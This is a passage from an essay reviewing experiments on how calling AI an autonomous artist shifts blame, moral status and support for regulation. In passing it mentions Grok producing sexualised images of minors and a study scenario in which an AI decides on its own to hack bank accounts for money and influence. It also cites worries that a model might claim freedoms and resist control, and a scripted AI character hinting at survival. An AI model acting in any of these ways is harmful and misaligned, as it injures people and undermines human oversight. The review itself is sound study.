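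In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, the journalist Parker Molloy collected the headlines, including Newsweek's "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes". The German broadcaster DW wrote that Grok was "searching for solutions" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). In *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*, Mishra and Sriram (2026) quoted the account's posts for Reuters much as they would a spokesperson's statements. They also reported that xAI answered questions with "Legacy Media Lies", even when the Canadian broadcaster CTV asked whether a person or the software had written one of the statements.

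Grok generated the apology in response to a user's prompt. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that xAI had not posted it. When another prompt asked for a "defiant non-apology", the same account produced one signed "Unapologetically, Grok", which 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content* reproduces. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) accused newsrooms of mistaking generated text for a corporate admission. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, argued that such coverage helps technology companies by making it seem that somebody has taken responsibility. Lorenz also quoted the reporter Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for colleagues with no other reply to print.

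But journalists cast Grok as the guilty party, while X and Musk mostly blamed the users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's first official response threatened to suspend people who prompted illegal images. According to Deepfake Watch, Musk argued on 14 January that Grok only acts on prompts, and Lawfare adds that he attributed some output to "adversarial hacking". Framing Grok as a tool can also deflect blame, because a tool's maker can point to whoever used it. The moral crumple zone does not quite fit here, since a user who asks for an illegal picture has a good deal of control.

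Neither framing protected the company from officials. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, Ireland and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* also reported that users immediately objected that an AI cannot feel regret. But people who reply to such posts are not typical readers, and someone who saw only the headline may well have thought that xAI had apologised.

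### A name, a dog and a favourite film

Joo (2024) tested both halves of scapegoating in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three accounts of AI wrongdoing based on real incidents. In one, a photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and in another, a program put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated how much mind the AI had and divided up the responsibility, on average giving the programmer 40.5%, the company 34.8%, the government 16.9% and the AI 7.8%.

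Participants who saw more mind in the AI blamed it more. Each additional point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more of the blame for the AI and 3 fewer for the company, while the programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly. When Joo separated the two kinds of mind, each point of perceived experience was associated with 4.1 percentage points more for the AI, and each point of perceived agency with only 1.0. Promoters of AI artists mostly advertise agency, so their publicity may shift less blame to the AI than the overall figure suggests. The paper repeats the AI's figures where the company's should be, so it is unclear which kind of mind was associated with less blame for the company.

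These are correlations, and because the shares had to total 100%, any increase for the AI meant a decrease for someone else. Joo then ran two experiments. In one, 163 people read about a program that allocated vaccines or censored news. The program was either a nameless AI or a character such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes coffee, and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*. In the other, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. It was either nameless or Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and "can make intentional decisions". Promoters present Tilly Norwood and Xania Monet in a similar way, though the offences in these experiments did not involve art.

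| Experiment | How participants assigned blame | The AI: with a persona / without | The company: with a persona / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines or news | A separate rating from 1 to 7 for each party | 3.03 / 2.36 | 6.04 / 5.63 |
| Children's videos | Shares of 100% | 10.2% / 5.8% | 23.2% / 29.5% |

The persona increased the AI's blame both times, although the AI remained the least blamed party. The drop in the company's blame was less consistent. When participants could rate everyone freely, they blamed the company slightly more if the AI had a persona, though chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.08). The persona reduced the company's blame only when they again had to divide 100%. That drop had a *p*-value of 0.045 on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test gives about 0.09. Joo had predicted that someone's blame would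 fall without specifying whose, though by the third study the results of the first had already suggested it would be the company's.

When shares of blame must add up to a fixed total, blame can appear to move from one party to another when it has not. Adding up the four average ratings from the vaccine and news experiment gives the company 30.0% of the fault when the AI is nameless and 29.6% when it has a persona. The company's share falls even though people blame it more, because the total grows faster than the company's own rating. The drop is tiny, but any extra blame for the AI lowers the other shares in the same way. Shares matter when several defendants split the same compensation, but they are a poor guide to whether the public has become more forgiving of a company. Joo also advises caution because the result depended on how participants assigned blame.

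Joo's personas also changed more than the name. One story described Tony as having situational awareness and making intentional decisions, which are claims about what the system can do. Tay "determined the order" of vaccination, whereas the nameless program "was used to determine" it. Readers may have reacted to any of these differences.

### When only the wording changes

Grammar can affect how much people blame one another. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment about a fire at a restaurant table. Readers blamed Mrs Smith more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result. Petersen and Almor wanted to know whether making an AI the subject of the verb would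 likewise increase blame on the AI, and reduce blame on the company behind it.

Their 122 participants, mostly first- and second-year students at the University of South Carolina, read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. whose health advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company was the subject of the first sentence. Both versions described the same events, so the comparison closely resembles the invented sentences about Lena and the harbour and is a much better test of a label than Joo's.

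Participants rated how responsible each party was from 1 to 100. The AI averaged 49.9 when the wording made it the agent and 49.1 when it did not. The company averaged 72.1 and 69.3, so participants blamed it slightly more when the AI was the agent, the opposite of what we would expect if the AI were a scapegoat. Petersen and Almor reasonably object that these averages mean little because many participants chose 0, 50 or 100, but the medians are also nearly identical. The AI's median was 50 in both versions, and the company's was 72 when the AI was the agent and 71 when it was not.

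Their evidence comes instead from statistical models that account for participants' self-reported experience with AI. The agentive wording increased blame of the AI among people with little experience (*p* = 0.032) but not among those with more. This fits their prediction that people who know little about AI are more easily influenced by how it is described. They also conclude that the wording reduced blame of the company among all participants, especially those with more experience.

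The second conclusion, that the wording reduces the company's blame for everyone and most among the experienced, does not follow from the model. The model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, so its main coefficient for wording gives the effect at only one level of experience, and a second coefficient gives the change in that effect as experience rises. For the company, the two coefficients have opposite signs (*z* = −2.01 and 2.42), so the effect weakens as experience rises and eventually reverses.

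The signs are also the same as in the model for the AI. If Petersen and Almor coded the two versions the same way in both models, the inexperienced participants who blamed the AI more also blamed the company more. That would explain the averages, since most participants reported very little experience. Even on the published interpretation, the people who let the company off most were not the ones who blamed the AI more, so no group clearly shows blame shifting from the company to the AI.

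The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of wording. With groups of 57 and 65, it would usually miss any difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue the company, which gave every reader a strong hint about whom to blame.

A much larger study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found no substantial effect on whom people blamed. Americans read seven or eight pages of news articles and other explanatory texts about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms,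 such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 who read alarming articles about AI. Those articles changed people's views of AI, so a single session can have an effect. The human-like wording made little or no difference to any of the outcomes, including the rankings. However, rankings can miss large shifts in blame, because a developer whose share falls from nearly all to just over half still comes first. Participants also judged harms that the articles had not mentioned. The study therefore shows that a few pages of human-like language about AI in general do not noticeably change whom people hold responsible. It did not test wording about the specific system that caused the harm, such as publicity for an AI artist.

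### Who decided to rob the bank

People do assign blame differently when the events change. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado describe Henry Brown, who uses a general-purpose AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, Brown tells it to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he asks it to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack. In a third, he only mentions that he needs funds for his political projects, and the system decides that money would increase its influence. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated how much blame Brown and the AI deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

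| Who chose what | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Here blame did shift from the person to the machine, even though the rating scales did not force a trade-off between them. When the AI chose the method, Brown's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 26. Blame did not shift further when the AI also chose the goal. If the same holds for art, audiences who already believe that an AI makes pictures by itself would not blame the people behind it any less on hearing that it also picked its own theme, as Botto's team announced. Brown still received nearly 50 points of blame in the third version, although he had done little more than tell a chatbot what he wanted.

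But readers had good reason to blame Brown less in the other versions, because he ordered a crime only in the first. To benefit in the same way, a promoter would have to persuade the public that the AI really had made the decisive choice.

Participants blamed an autonomous AI less than a human who made the same choice. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack the bank. The human received about 94 points of blame, against 74 for an AI that did the same. The AI's autonomy did not excuse the company that built it. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, participants blamed the AI more than the developer, but rated the developer as at least as much a cause of the theft as the AI, which had chosen and carried out the hacking. They judged a developer who had skipped the tests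 about as severely as one who had run them, seen the danger and released the system anyway.

One result does suggest that the way an AI is described can reduce someone's blame. Carro and Lagnado retold the second story with the AI split into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame dropped from 49.7 to 28.2, although he had made the same request. Participants may have seen the two parts as separate culprits and given each a little of the blame that would have gone to him. However, the groups compared were recruited separately and had average ages of about 38 and 45, so the retelling may not be the only cause. Brown was also the AI's user, whereas critics of the artist label worry that companies and promoters will escape blame.

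### Beliefs that a sentence does not change

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), a sentence describing an AI as more autonomous had no significant effect on blame. The 538 participants read about a hospital whose AI decides which patients to treat first, and some also read that the system had learned to do this without explicit rules from its developer. The added sentence was meant to make the decision seem less under the developer's control, but it didn't work as intended. The published test does show a small difference in perceived control (*F* = 6.00), although the paper calls it not significant, so the sentence may have shifted opinions slightly or in the wrong direction.

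Lima and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs about how much control programmers have over their programs may be hard to change. Consistent with this, Mikalonytė and Kneer's readers doubted that a robot had painted intentionally, even though the story said that it had decided to paint. But Carro and Lagnado's participants apparently accepted that an AI had chosen to hack a bank. The story they read explained the system's reasoning over several sentences and described an outcome that Brown had not requested. A vivid account of an AI's choices is probably more persuasive than a bare statement that it is autonomous.

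People's existing views on blaming machines mattered more. Lima and colleagues asked participants in all three of their studies to explain their judgments. Those who stressed the machine's part in the decision gave it about 1.8 points more blame on a seven-point scale than others did, and those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. The first group also blamed the developer slightly more, by 0.3 points.

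*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), an earlier study of bail decisions, found that people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for the same task. But they assigned the humans more responsibility for future duties, such as protecting the defendant's rights. So someone can blame the AI for a bad decision and still expect people to prevent the next one.

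Presenting an AI as more capable might reduce its blame when nobody knows what went wrong. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 young adults in Japan play a game for money against a person, a small robot and a computer. All three opponents made random choices, and the researchers gave participants a false average so that everyone would think they had done badly. Participants who considered the robot more capable of planning and acting after the game saw it as less of a cause of their poor result, but those who considered it more capable of feeling held it more responsible.

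The study is small and did not vary the robot's description, so the pattern it found can't be attributed to publicity. It is still a useful check on Joo's finding that perceived agency goes with more blame, because in Joo's stories the AI had plainly done wrong. Complaints about art are often more like the game, since the fault for a picture that is dull or looks too much like another artist's work may lie with the system, the prompt or the person who chose it from a thousand others. Viewers who believe the system is brilliant may blame the human.

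### Testing the label on its own

A label alone probably adds a little to the AI's blame, at least when it comes with a name and a personality. There is no good evidence that it reduces blame on the company or artist, and a promoter who expects that protection is relying on results that mostly come from studies that made people divide 100% of the blame. Using AI also did not significantly reduce the user's blame in any country where Earp and colleagues made the comparison. People do blame a person less when they are given a believable account in which the machine made the harmful choice. A promoter who persuades them with a false account of that kind has misled them about the facts.

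None of these experiments involved a work of art that did harm, so a direct test should use one. Researchers could describe a gallery that sells a portrait made with AI, which turns out to copy a living painter's work. Half the participants would read that the gallery's AI painted it, and half that the gallery's staff made it with AI. Both versions would give the same account of who chose the subject and who picked the image. In each group, some participants would see the names of the gallery and the software company, and others only the AI's name, because the wording can keep readers from noticing the people involved only if they aren't named.

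Participants should then rate each party separately and say how much each should pay the painter, with no fixed total. Scapegoating would mean a higher rating for the AI and a lower rating or smaller payment for the gallery or the company. As with the proposed experiment on credit, about 800 people would be enough to detect a small effect of the wording. To conclude that the label is harmless, the researchers would also need to decide beforehand the smallest fall in blame that would matter. Hou and colleagues suggest that effects could build up with repeated exposure, so a second group could follow an AI artist's publicity for several weeks before reading about the copied portrait.

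Researchers could run a simpler test based on the Grok coverage, showing some people a headline in which Grok apologises and others one stating that a user had prompted the chatbot to write an apology. They could ask both groups first whether xAI had apologised, and then how much the company was to blame.

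## Whether seeing AI as a creator raises its moral status

People who blame an AI are treating it as a moral agent. Hertzmann warned that people who accept an AI as an artist will come to treat it as a moral patient too.

People who see AI as a creator would probably come to give it higher moral status through a chain of inferences. The system makes pictures, so it must intend to make them. If it has intentions, it can probably feel. If it can feel, its treatment matters for its own sake. The step from intention to feeling is weak, since a chess program pursues a goal and few people conclude that it enjoys winning. But people may make the inference anyway, and researchers can test each link. If people don't make one of these inferences, publicity about AI artists should not change the moral status they give AI, unless they reach the same conclusion more directly.

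### Whether a picture suggests a mind

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, tested the first link on 470 Americans. One group read a short account of AI in the arts and then saw a picture credited to an AI. A second group saw the same pictures credited to Mika J. Baker, a fictional artist, and a third saw no picture. Midjourney generated all the pictures. Everyone then rated the agency and experience of AI in general on scales from 1 to 7.

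Seeing AI art did not make AI seem to have more of a mind. The group that saw it gave AI an average of 2.70 for agency, against 2.89 for the group that saw "Baker's" work and 2.77 for the group that saw nothing. For experience, the averages were 1.40, 1.48 and 1.44, in the same order. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the study was large enough to usually detect a difference of 0.29 standard deviations.

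Participants who were more willing to call AI an artist attributed more experience to it (a correlation of 0.38). But the correlation was similar (0.28) among people who believed they had seen a human's work, so the link probably reflects opinions of AI that participants already held.

One picture with a brief credit is weak publicity, and Malecki and colleagues suspect that any change would take longer or need repeated exposure. Describing how the AI works may have a larger effect. Epstein and colleagues' readers rated SARA somewhat more human-like than ImageBrush, but the score mainly reflects agency.

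People see some mind in an AI artist, but less than in a human one. Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, showed abstract pictures to 176 Germans and 381 Americans and credited them to an AI or to a fictitious artist named Baker. Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, ran two experiments with about 250 people each. The first used a video of improvised piano music and painting, and the second used a piece of music. Participants in both rated the artist's sensitivity. An AI had produced all the works, so only the credit differed.

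| Study | Quality rated | Human artist | AI artist | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messingschlager and Appel, Germany | Agency (1–5) | 3.22 | 2.74 | 0.56 |
| Messingschlager and Appel, Germany | Experience (1–5) | 3.32 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Messingschlager and Appel, United States | Agency (1–5) | 3.85 | 2.54 | 1.43 |
| Messingschlager and Appel, United States | Experience (1–5) | 3.96 | 2.02 | 2.05 |
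| Agudo and colleagues, video | Sensitivity (0–10) | 5.84 | 4.03 | 0.68 |
| Agudo and colleagues, music | Sensitivity (0–10) | 6.90 | 5.53 | 0.66 |

The gap in experience is very large. The gap in sensitivity is smaller, perhaps because the word can describe a performer's touch as well as a capacity to feel. Agudo and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined, so a rating of 4.03 doesn't show that people believed the AI had feelings.

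At the end of the music experiment, the researchers reversed what they had told each group about whether the artist was a human or an AI. People first told that the artist was human lowered their ratings of the artist's sensitivity when they heard it was an AI (*d* = 0.65). People first told that it was an AI did not significantly raise their ratings when they heard it was human.

Messingschlager and Appel's data also bear on the second link, from intentions to feelings. The more participants thought the artist could plan, the more they tended to think it could feel, with a correlation of 0.65 in Germany and 0.89 in the United States. The human artist scored higher on both, which alone could produce a correlation. But the published averages and standard deviations imply correlations of about 0.70 and 0.83 even among people who read about the same kind of artist. Some participants may have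 rated everything highly, though, and a correlation cannot show that one belief leads to the other.

### An assistant that switches itself on

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, varied how independent an AI seemed and measured whether people then thought it could feel. Their four experiments, with 2,702 American adults, were all about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information.

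In the first experiment, 129 people read that Corion acts completely independently and can switch itself on at any time. In their story, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, stopped its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. Another 125 people read that Corion can never switch itself on and that it stayed off after the same breeze. Both groups then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime when its colleagues could stop.

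People who read about the independent version of Corion rated its capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 (*d* = 1.30), although the descriptions of its independence did not mention feelings. They also showed more moral consideration for AI in general, agreeing more with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.44).

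The second experiment reversed the test. Corion either felt "intense pleasure" in the breeze or felt nothing, and readers of the version with pleasure rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. Experiments 3 and 4 described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, calculated from the published test statistics where Pauketat and colleagues used another measure. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

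| What readers judged | Corion described as autonomous (experiments 1 / 3 / 4) | Corion described as sentient (experiments 2 / 3 / 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's other capacity (sentience or autonomy) | 1.30 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 1.64 / 0.44 / 0.42 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 / 0.22 / 0.24 | – / 0.41 / 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 / – / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.24 |
| AIs are harmful | 0.28 / 0.24 / 0.11 | 0.32 / – / – |
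| Support for bans on advanced AI | – / – / – | 0.30 / −0.15 / – |

Sentience had larger effects than autonomy overall, averaging 0.90 across all outcomes compared with 0.70. Much of that difference came from how much mind people saw in Corion. The effects on moral consideration were closer, and autonomy's effect in the first experiment was slightly larger than sentience's in the second.

Autonomy raised perceived sentience much less in experiments 3 and 4, where every reader was also told whether Corion could feel and so had little to guess. The 30-point effect in the first experiment shows what people assume when a description doesn't mention feelings, as is often the case in publicity about AI artists. A plain statement that the system does not feel, like the one in Ai-Da's speech to the House of Lords, should therefore prevent most of the effect.

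The 30-point rise probably also overstates how much feeling people inferred. The comparison machine was so inert that it couldn't turn itself on, while the independent Corion responded to a breeze, which suggests that it has senses. Pauketat and colleagues averaged answers about feeling pain with answers about perceiving through the senses, so part of the rise may reflect a belief that Corion can detect changes around it, as a thermometer does, rather than a belief that it can suffer.

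Autonomy alone seems to be enough for people to give AIs more moral consideration. In experiment 4, readers told that Corion was autonomous but could not feel gave AIs more consideration than readers told it was neither autonomous nor sentient. Describing Corion as both did not raise consideration significantly more than describing it as only one. Some readers may have doubted that such an independent machine felt nothing. Others may think that something with its own goals deserves respect even if it cannot feel, and philosophers also debate whether autonomy can be a basis for moral status.

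The policy measure combined three questions about banning advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". Describing AIs as autonomous made them seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but never increased support for bans. Describing them as sentient increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. So a single description can make people slightly more considerate towards AI and slightly more afraid of it without increasing their support for bans. Milder rules might have attracted more support.

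Corion is an assistant, so applying these results to AI artists is an inference. Its decision to read about wind instead of doing sums resembles Botto's reported choice of its own theme, so people could plausibly react to Botto in a similar way. But people who read about Corion largely believed the description, rating the independent version's autonomy at about 75 out of 100. Mikalonytė and Kneer's readers were more doubtful that their robot had meant to paint an abstract picture. If people are more sceptical about art than about office work, publicity for an AI artist will have a weaker effect than Corion's description did.

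### Robot puppies and image generators

The last link, from seeming able to feel to seeming to deserve moral concern, has the best support. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 American adults each rated 13 of 26 entities from 0 to 100. The entities ranged from a rock to an adult human and included 14 AI systems, among them the image generator DALL-E. Participants judged DALL-E about as capable of pain and pleasure as a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and less deserving of moral concern than an ant.

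AI systems gained little moral concern from seeming able to plan. Participants saw the most agency in Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy (39 points), and the least in Jennie, a robot puppy (22). Yet Jennie received the most moral concern of all the AI systems (36), while Cicero received less than even the chatbots. Jennie also scored highest for experience, though only 17 points. Across the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral concern more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did.

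Agency was still linked to moral concern, and the link was stronger for AI systems than for the other entities. This fits the finding that readers gave Corion some consideration for its autonomy even when they learned that it had no feelings.

These products differ in many ways, so the ratings cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. But a lifelike body probably raises moral concern, because the humanoid robot Sophia and the puppy were rated highest. If the same is true of AI artists, Ai-Da's face will raise its moral status more than Botto's working method will raise Botto's.

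### What the public and AI researchers believe

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which things are perceived or felt, as when someone sees a colour or is in pain. The median member of the public thought there was a 5% chance that an AI system already had subjective experience, and the median researcher thought there was a 1% chance. For 2034, the median estimates were 30% among the public and 25% among researchers. For 2100, they were 60% and 70%.

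Respondents also said how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. Publicity for an AI artist would have to raise a typical person's confidence a great deal to reach that level. It might matter more for the minority who already think AI feelings are quite likely, and whose answers raise the public's average estimate for 2024 to 16%.

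The survey's one clue about creators is that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to write complex books, or to work as a therapist or a judge. There was no task in the survey that a majority of the researchers thought required it.

A member of the public who holds this belief and hears that an AI has written a complex book could conclude that the AI has feelings, or could deny that it is really the author. The second reaction is probably more common, since most people are unwilling to call AI systems artists. If the researchers are right, even when an AI really has created something remarkable, such as the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, that is not evidence that it has feelings.

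Convincing people that an AI feels would not necessarily make them kind to it either. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to consider a system that they were confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities in both groups wanted it to have duties, including answering for its actions. Fewer respondents supported protecting it, for example by law, and the fewest supported granting it autonomy or rights such as voting. Both groups were split on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake.

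### The dispute over AI welfare

Some researchers think developers should act before anyone knows whether AI systems feel. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others argued in 2024 that a realistic possibility that a system has subjective experience is reason enough to consider risks to its welfare and reduce them, according to a summary by Dreksler and colleagues, whose survey Sebo co-wrote. The argument doesn't depend on current systems being conscious. Similarly, a cook who is unsure whether lobsters feel pain can decide to kill them quickly, because the precaution is easy and the mistake could be serious.

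Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* that "the illusion of consciousness" is what matters in the near term, because people who believe AI is conscious will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He considers debates about whether AI can truly be conscious a distraction. He proposes building AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison) and does not claim feelings like shame or jealousy, or a wish to live independently of people.

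Suleyman later added an argument about control in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He wrote that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer", and criticised the AI company Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a constitution stating that the company is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient. He fears that a model trained on such a document will act as though it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people may be unable to control it.

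Microsoft AI's CEO would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). He opposes trying to build conscious machines (Christopher, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*), and he wants developers to stop training a model if there are signs that it can feel or suffer (ynet, 2026, *זה יהיה חסר אחריות*).

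Suleyman and the advocates of precaution therefore disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing. Long and colleagues argue that the possibility of harming a being that can feel justifies precautions now. Suleyman thinks precautions can themselves do harm by encouraging both the public and the model to treat the model as conscious.

His certainty that no AI feels anything is hard to reconcile with his proposal to watch for signs of suffering. The proposal assumes that a model could suffer and that developers would notice, but the median respondent in each of Dreksler's groups put the chance that we could tell at only 60%. Developers who trained a model never to mention feelings would also lose one of the obvious signs. Anthropic has the opposite problem, because a model trained on a document that leaves its moral status open may well write about that status whether or not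 it feels anything. Under either policy, what a model writes about its own feelings is poor evidence of whether it has them.

### A newsletter for a retired model

Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and then gave it a newsletter, *Claude's Corner*, with weekly essays planned for at least three months.

*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Anthropic's "retirement interviews" with models, whose preferences its staff try to act on. In Opus 3's interview, the model's answers expressed an interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside its conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model's reply was enthusiastic. Anthropic wrote that it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models. It gave "precautionary and prudential reasons" for building trusting relationships with them, and thought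 it worth acting on their preferences at least when this takes few resources.

In the statement, Anthropic describes the newsletter as a response to Opus 3's request, though the blog was the staff's idea. Anthropic also conceded that such interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, since the context can bias the answers. The Decoder criticized the company in the headline of its article, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

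The newsletter presents an AI as an author, but the announcement also describes what people do. Staff experiment with the prompts, review each essay and post it by hand. They promised not to edit the essays and to veto them only in exceptional cases, and they said that the model does not speak for the company. Someone who reads the announcement learns more about who did what than a visitor to the Belamy auction did, though someone who comes across a single essay may not. The newsletter also keeps attention on a model that, by Anthropic's account, many of its users love, so it is good publicity whatever its value to the model.

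### What creator publicity adds to the debate

Publicity for AI artists could inform this debate by accurately describing what the systems do without human help, but some of it has given false signs of an inner life. Tilly Norwood's line about "very small treasons" suggested a character with a will to survive, but it reflected a trait that Van der Velden had scripted. The line also resembles claims that Suleyman wants developers to prevent.

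Simply telling people that an AI made a picture probably misleads them very little, since it did not change how much mind Malecki's participants attributed to AI. Describing a system as setting its own goals is more likely to mislead, because people may infer feelings that nobody has claimed it has. The effect may be strongest when the system also has a human face and seems to fear deletion, but no experiment has tested that combination in an AI presented as an artist.

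Publicity can also lead people to underestimate an AI's moral status. People who learn that Norwood's rebelliousness was scripted have good reason to dismiss the next AI that appears to object to something, even if nobody scripted its objection. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people could make either error, growing attached to a system that feels nothing or ignoring one that has feelings. Promoters could reduce both risks by saying which traits they wrote themselves, as Van der Velden did.

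## Whether the framing changes support for oversight

Publicity for AI artists could also affect what people want governments to do about AI. Oversight covers rules and checks on AI and its makers, such as disclosure duties, liability, audits and bans. The publicity might alarm people into wanting stricter rules, or lead them to blame the machine and put less pressure on the company behind it. The way one system is described may also have little effect, if opinions on regulation depend on broader views, such as how dangerous AI seems in general.

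### Robots that could ignore orders

The clearest evidence of alarm comes from *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), which showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. It presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots thought robots in general were more threatening to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also viewed robots more negatively and opposed robotics research more strongly. The sense of threat statistically accounted for much of this opposition, and worries about jobs and safety often mattered more than worries about human identity.

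By contrast, describing the assistant Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful but did not increase support for bans. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Złotowski and colleagues | Pauketat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Video of robots doing tasks | Written description of an assistant |
| What independence meant | The robots could disregard commands | Corion could switch itself on and change its goals |
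| Policy question | Opposition to robotics research | Support for bans on advanced AI, including "AI-enhanced humans" |
| Effect of autonomy | More opposition | No significant change in three experiments |

Any of these differences could explain the results, and we cannot separate them because they occur together. The most likely explanations are the claim about disobedience and the policy question. A robot described as able to ignore orders sounds threatening, whereas Corion used its freedom to read about wind. Złotowski and colleagues also asked about research on the kind of machine in their video, while the Corion study asked about banning enhanced humans, which an assistant that changes its own reading list gives people little reason to support.

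The year each study was run probably matters less. Pauketat and colleagues ran experiments before and after ChatGPT appeared, and autonomy made no significant difference to support for bans in either period. But the robot study came several years before the later Corion experiments, and people may have become used to machines that seem independent in that time.

Most publicity for AI artists resembles the description of Corion more than the video. Botto's team announced that Botto had chosen its own theme, which is a mild form of independence. Tilly Norwood's line about "very small treasons" is closer to disobedience, so it might alarm people where Botto's announcement would not.

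### How far a little fear goes

People who fear AI tend to want more regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Among people with similar demographics and similar trust in government, AI companies and AI technology, those who perceived one standard deviation more risk from AI were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing its development and 0.59 more supportive of banning advanced forms of it. These are correlations, and some people may describe AI as dangerous because they already want a ban.

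Even if fear causes people to support bans, a description like Corion's frightens them too little to have much effect. In the largest Corion experiment, with 1,451 people, describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm by only 0.11 standard deviations. Perceived harm had a correlation of 0.58 with support for bans. If that correlation were entirely causal, the extra fear would raise support for bans by about 0.11 × 0.58, or 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need around 8,000 people to detect an effect that small four times out of five.

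The measured effect was almost zero, with a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations either way. The description may therefore have changed support for bans slightly, but probably not by much. Publicity would have to be much more frightening, as the video of disobedient robots perhaps was, to change opinion noticeably.

There is even less evidence that autonomous-creator framing protects companies from regulation by shifting blame to the AI, because the blame experiments found no reliable drop in blame for the company. The framing could more plausibly reduce support for regulation by increasing trust. In Bullock and colleagues' analysis, people who trusted AI technologies more were less supportive of both a slowdown and bans, and those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of a slowdown. A likeable AI singer might increase trust in AI and so reduce demand for rules, but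 none of these studies tested this.

### What opinions on regulation rest on

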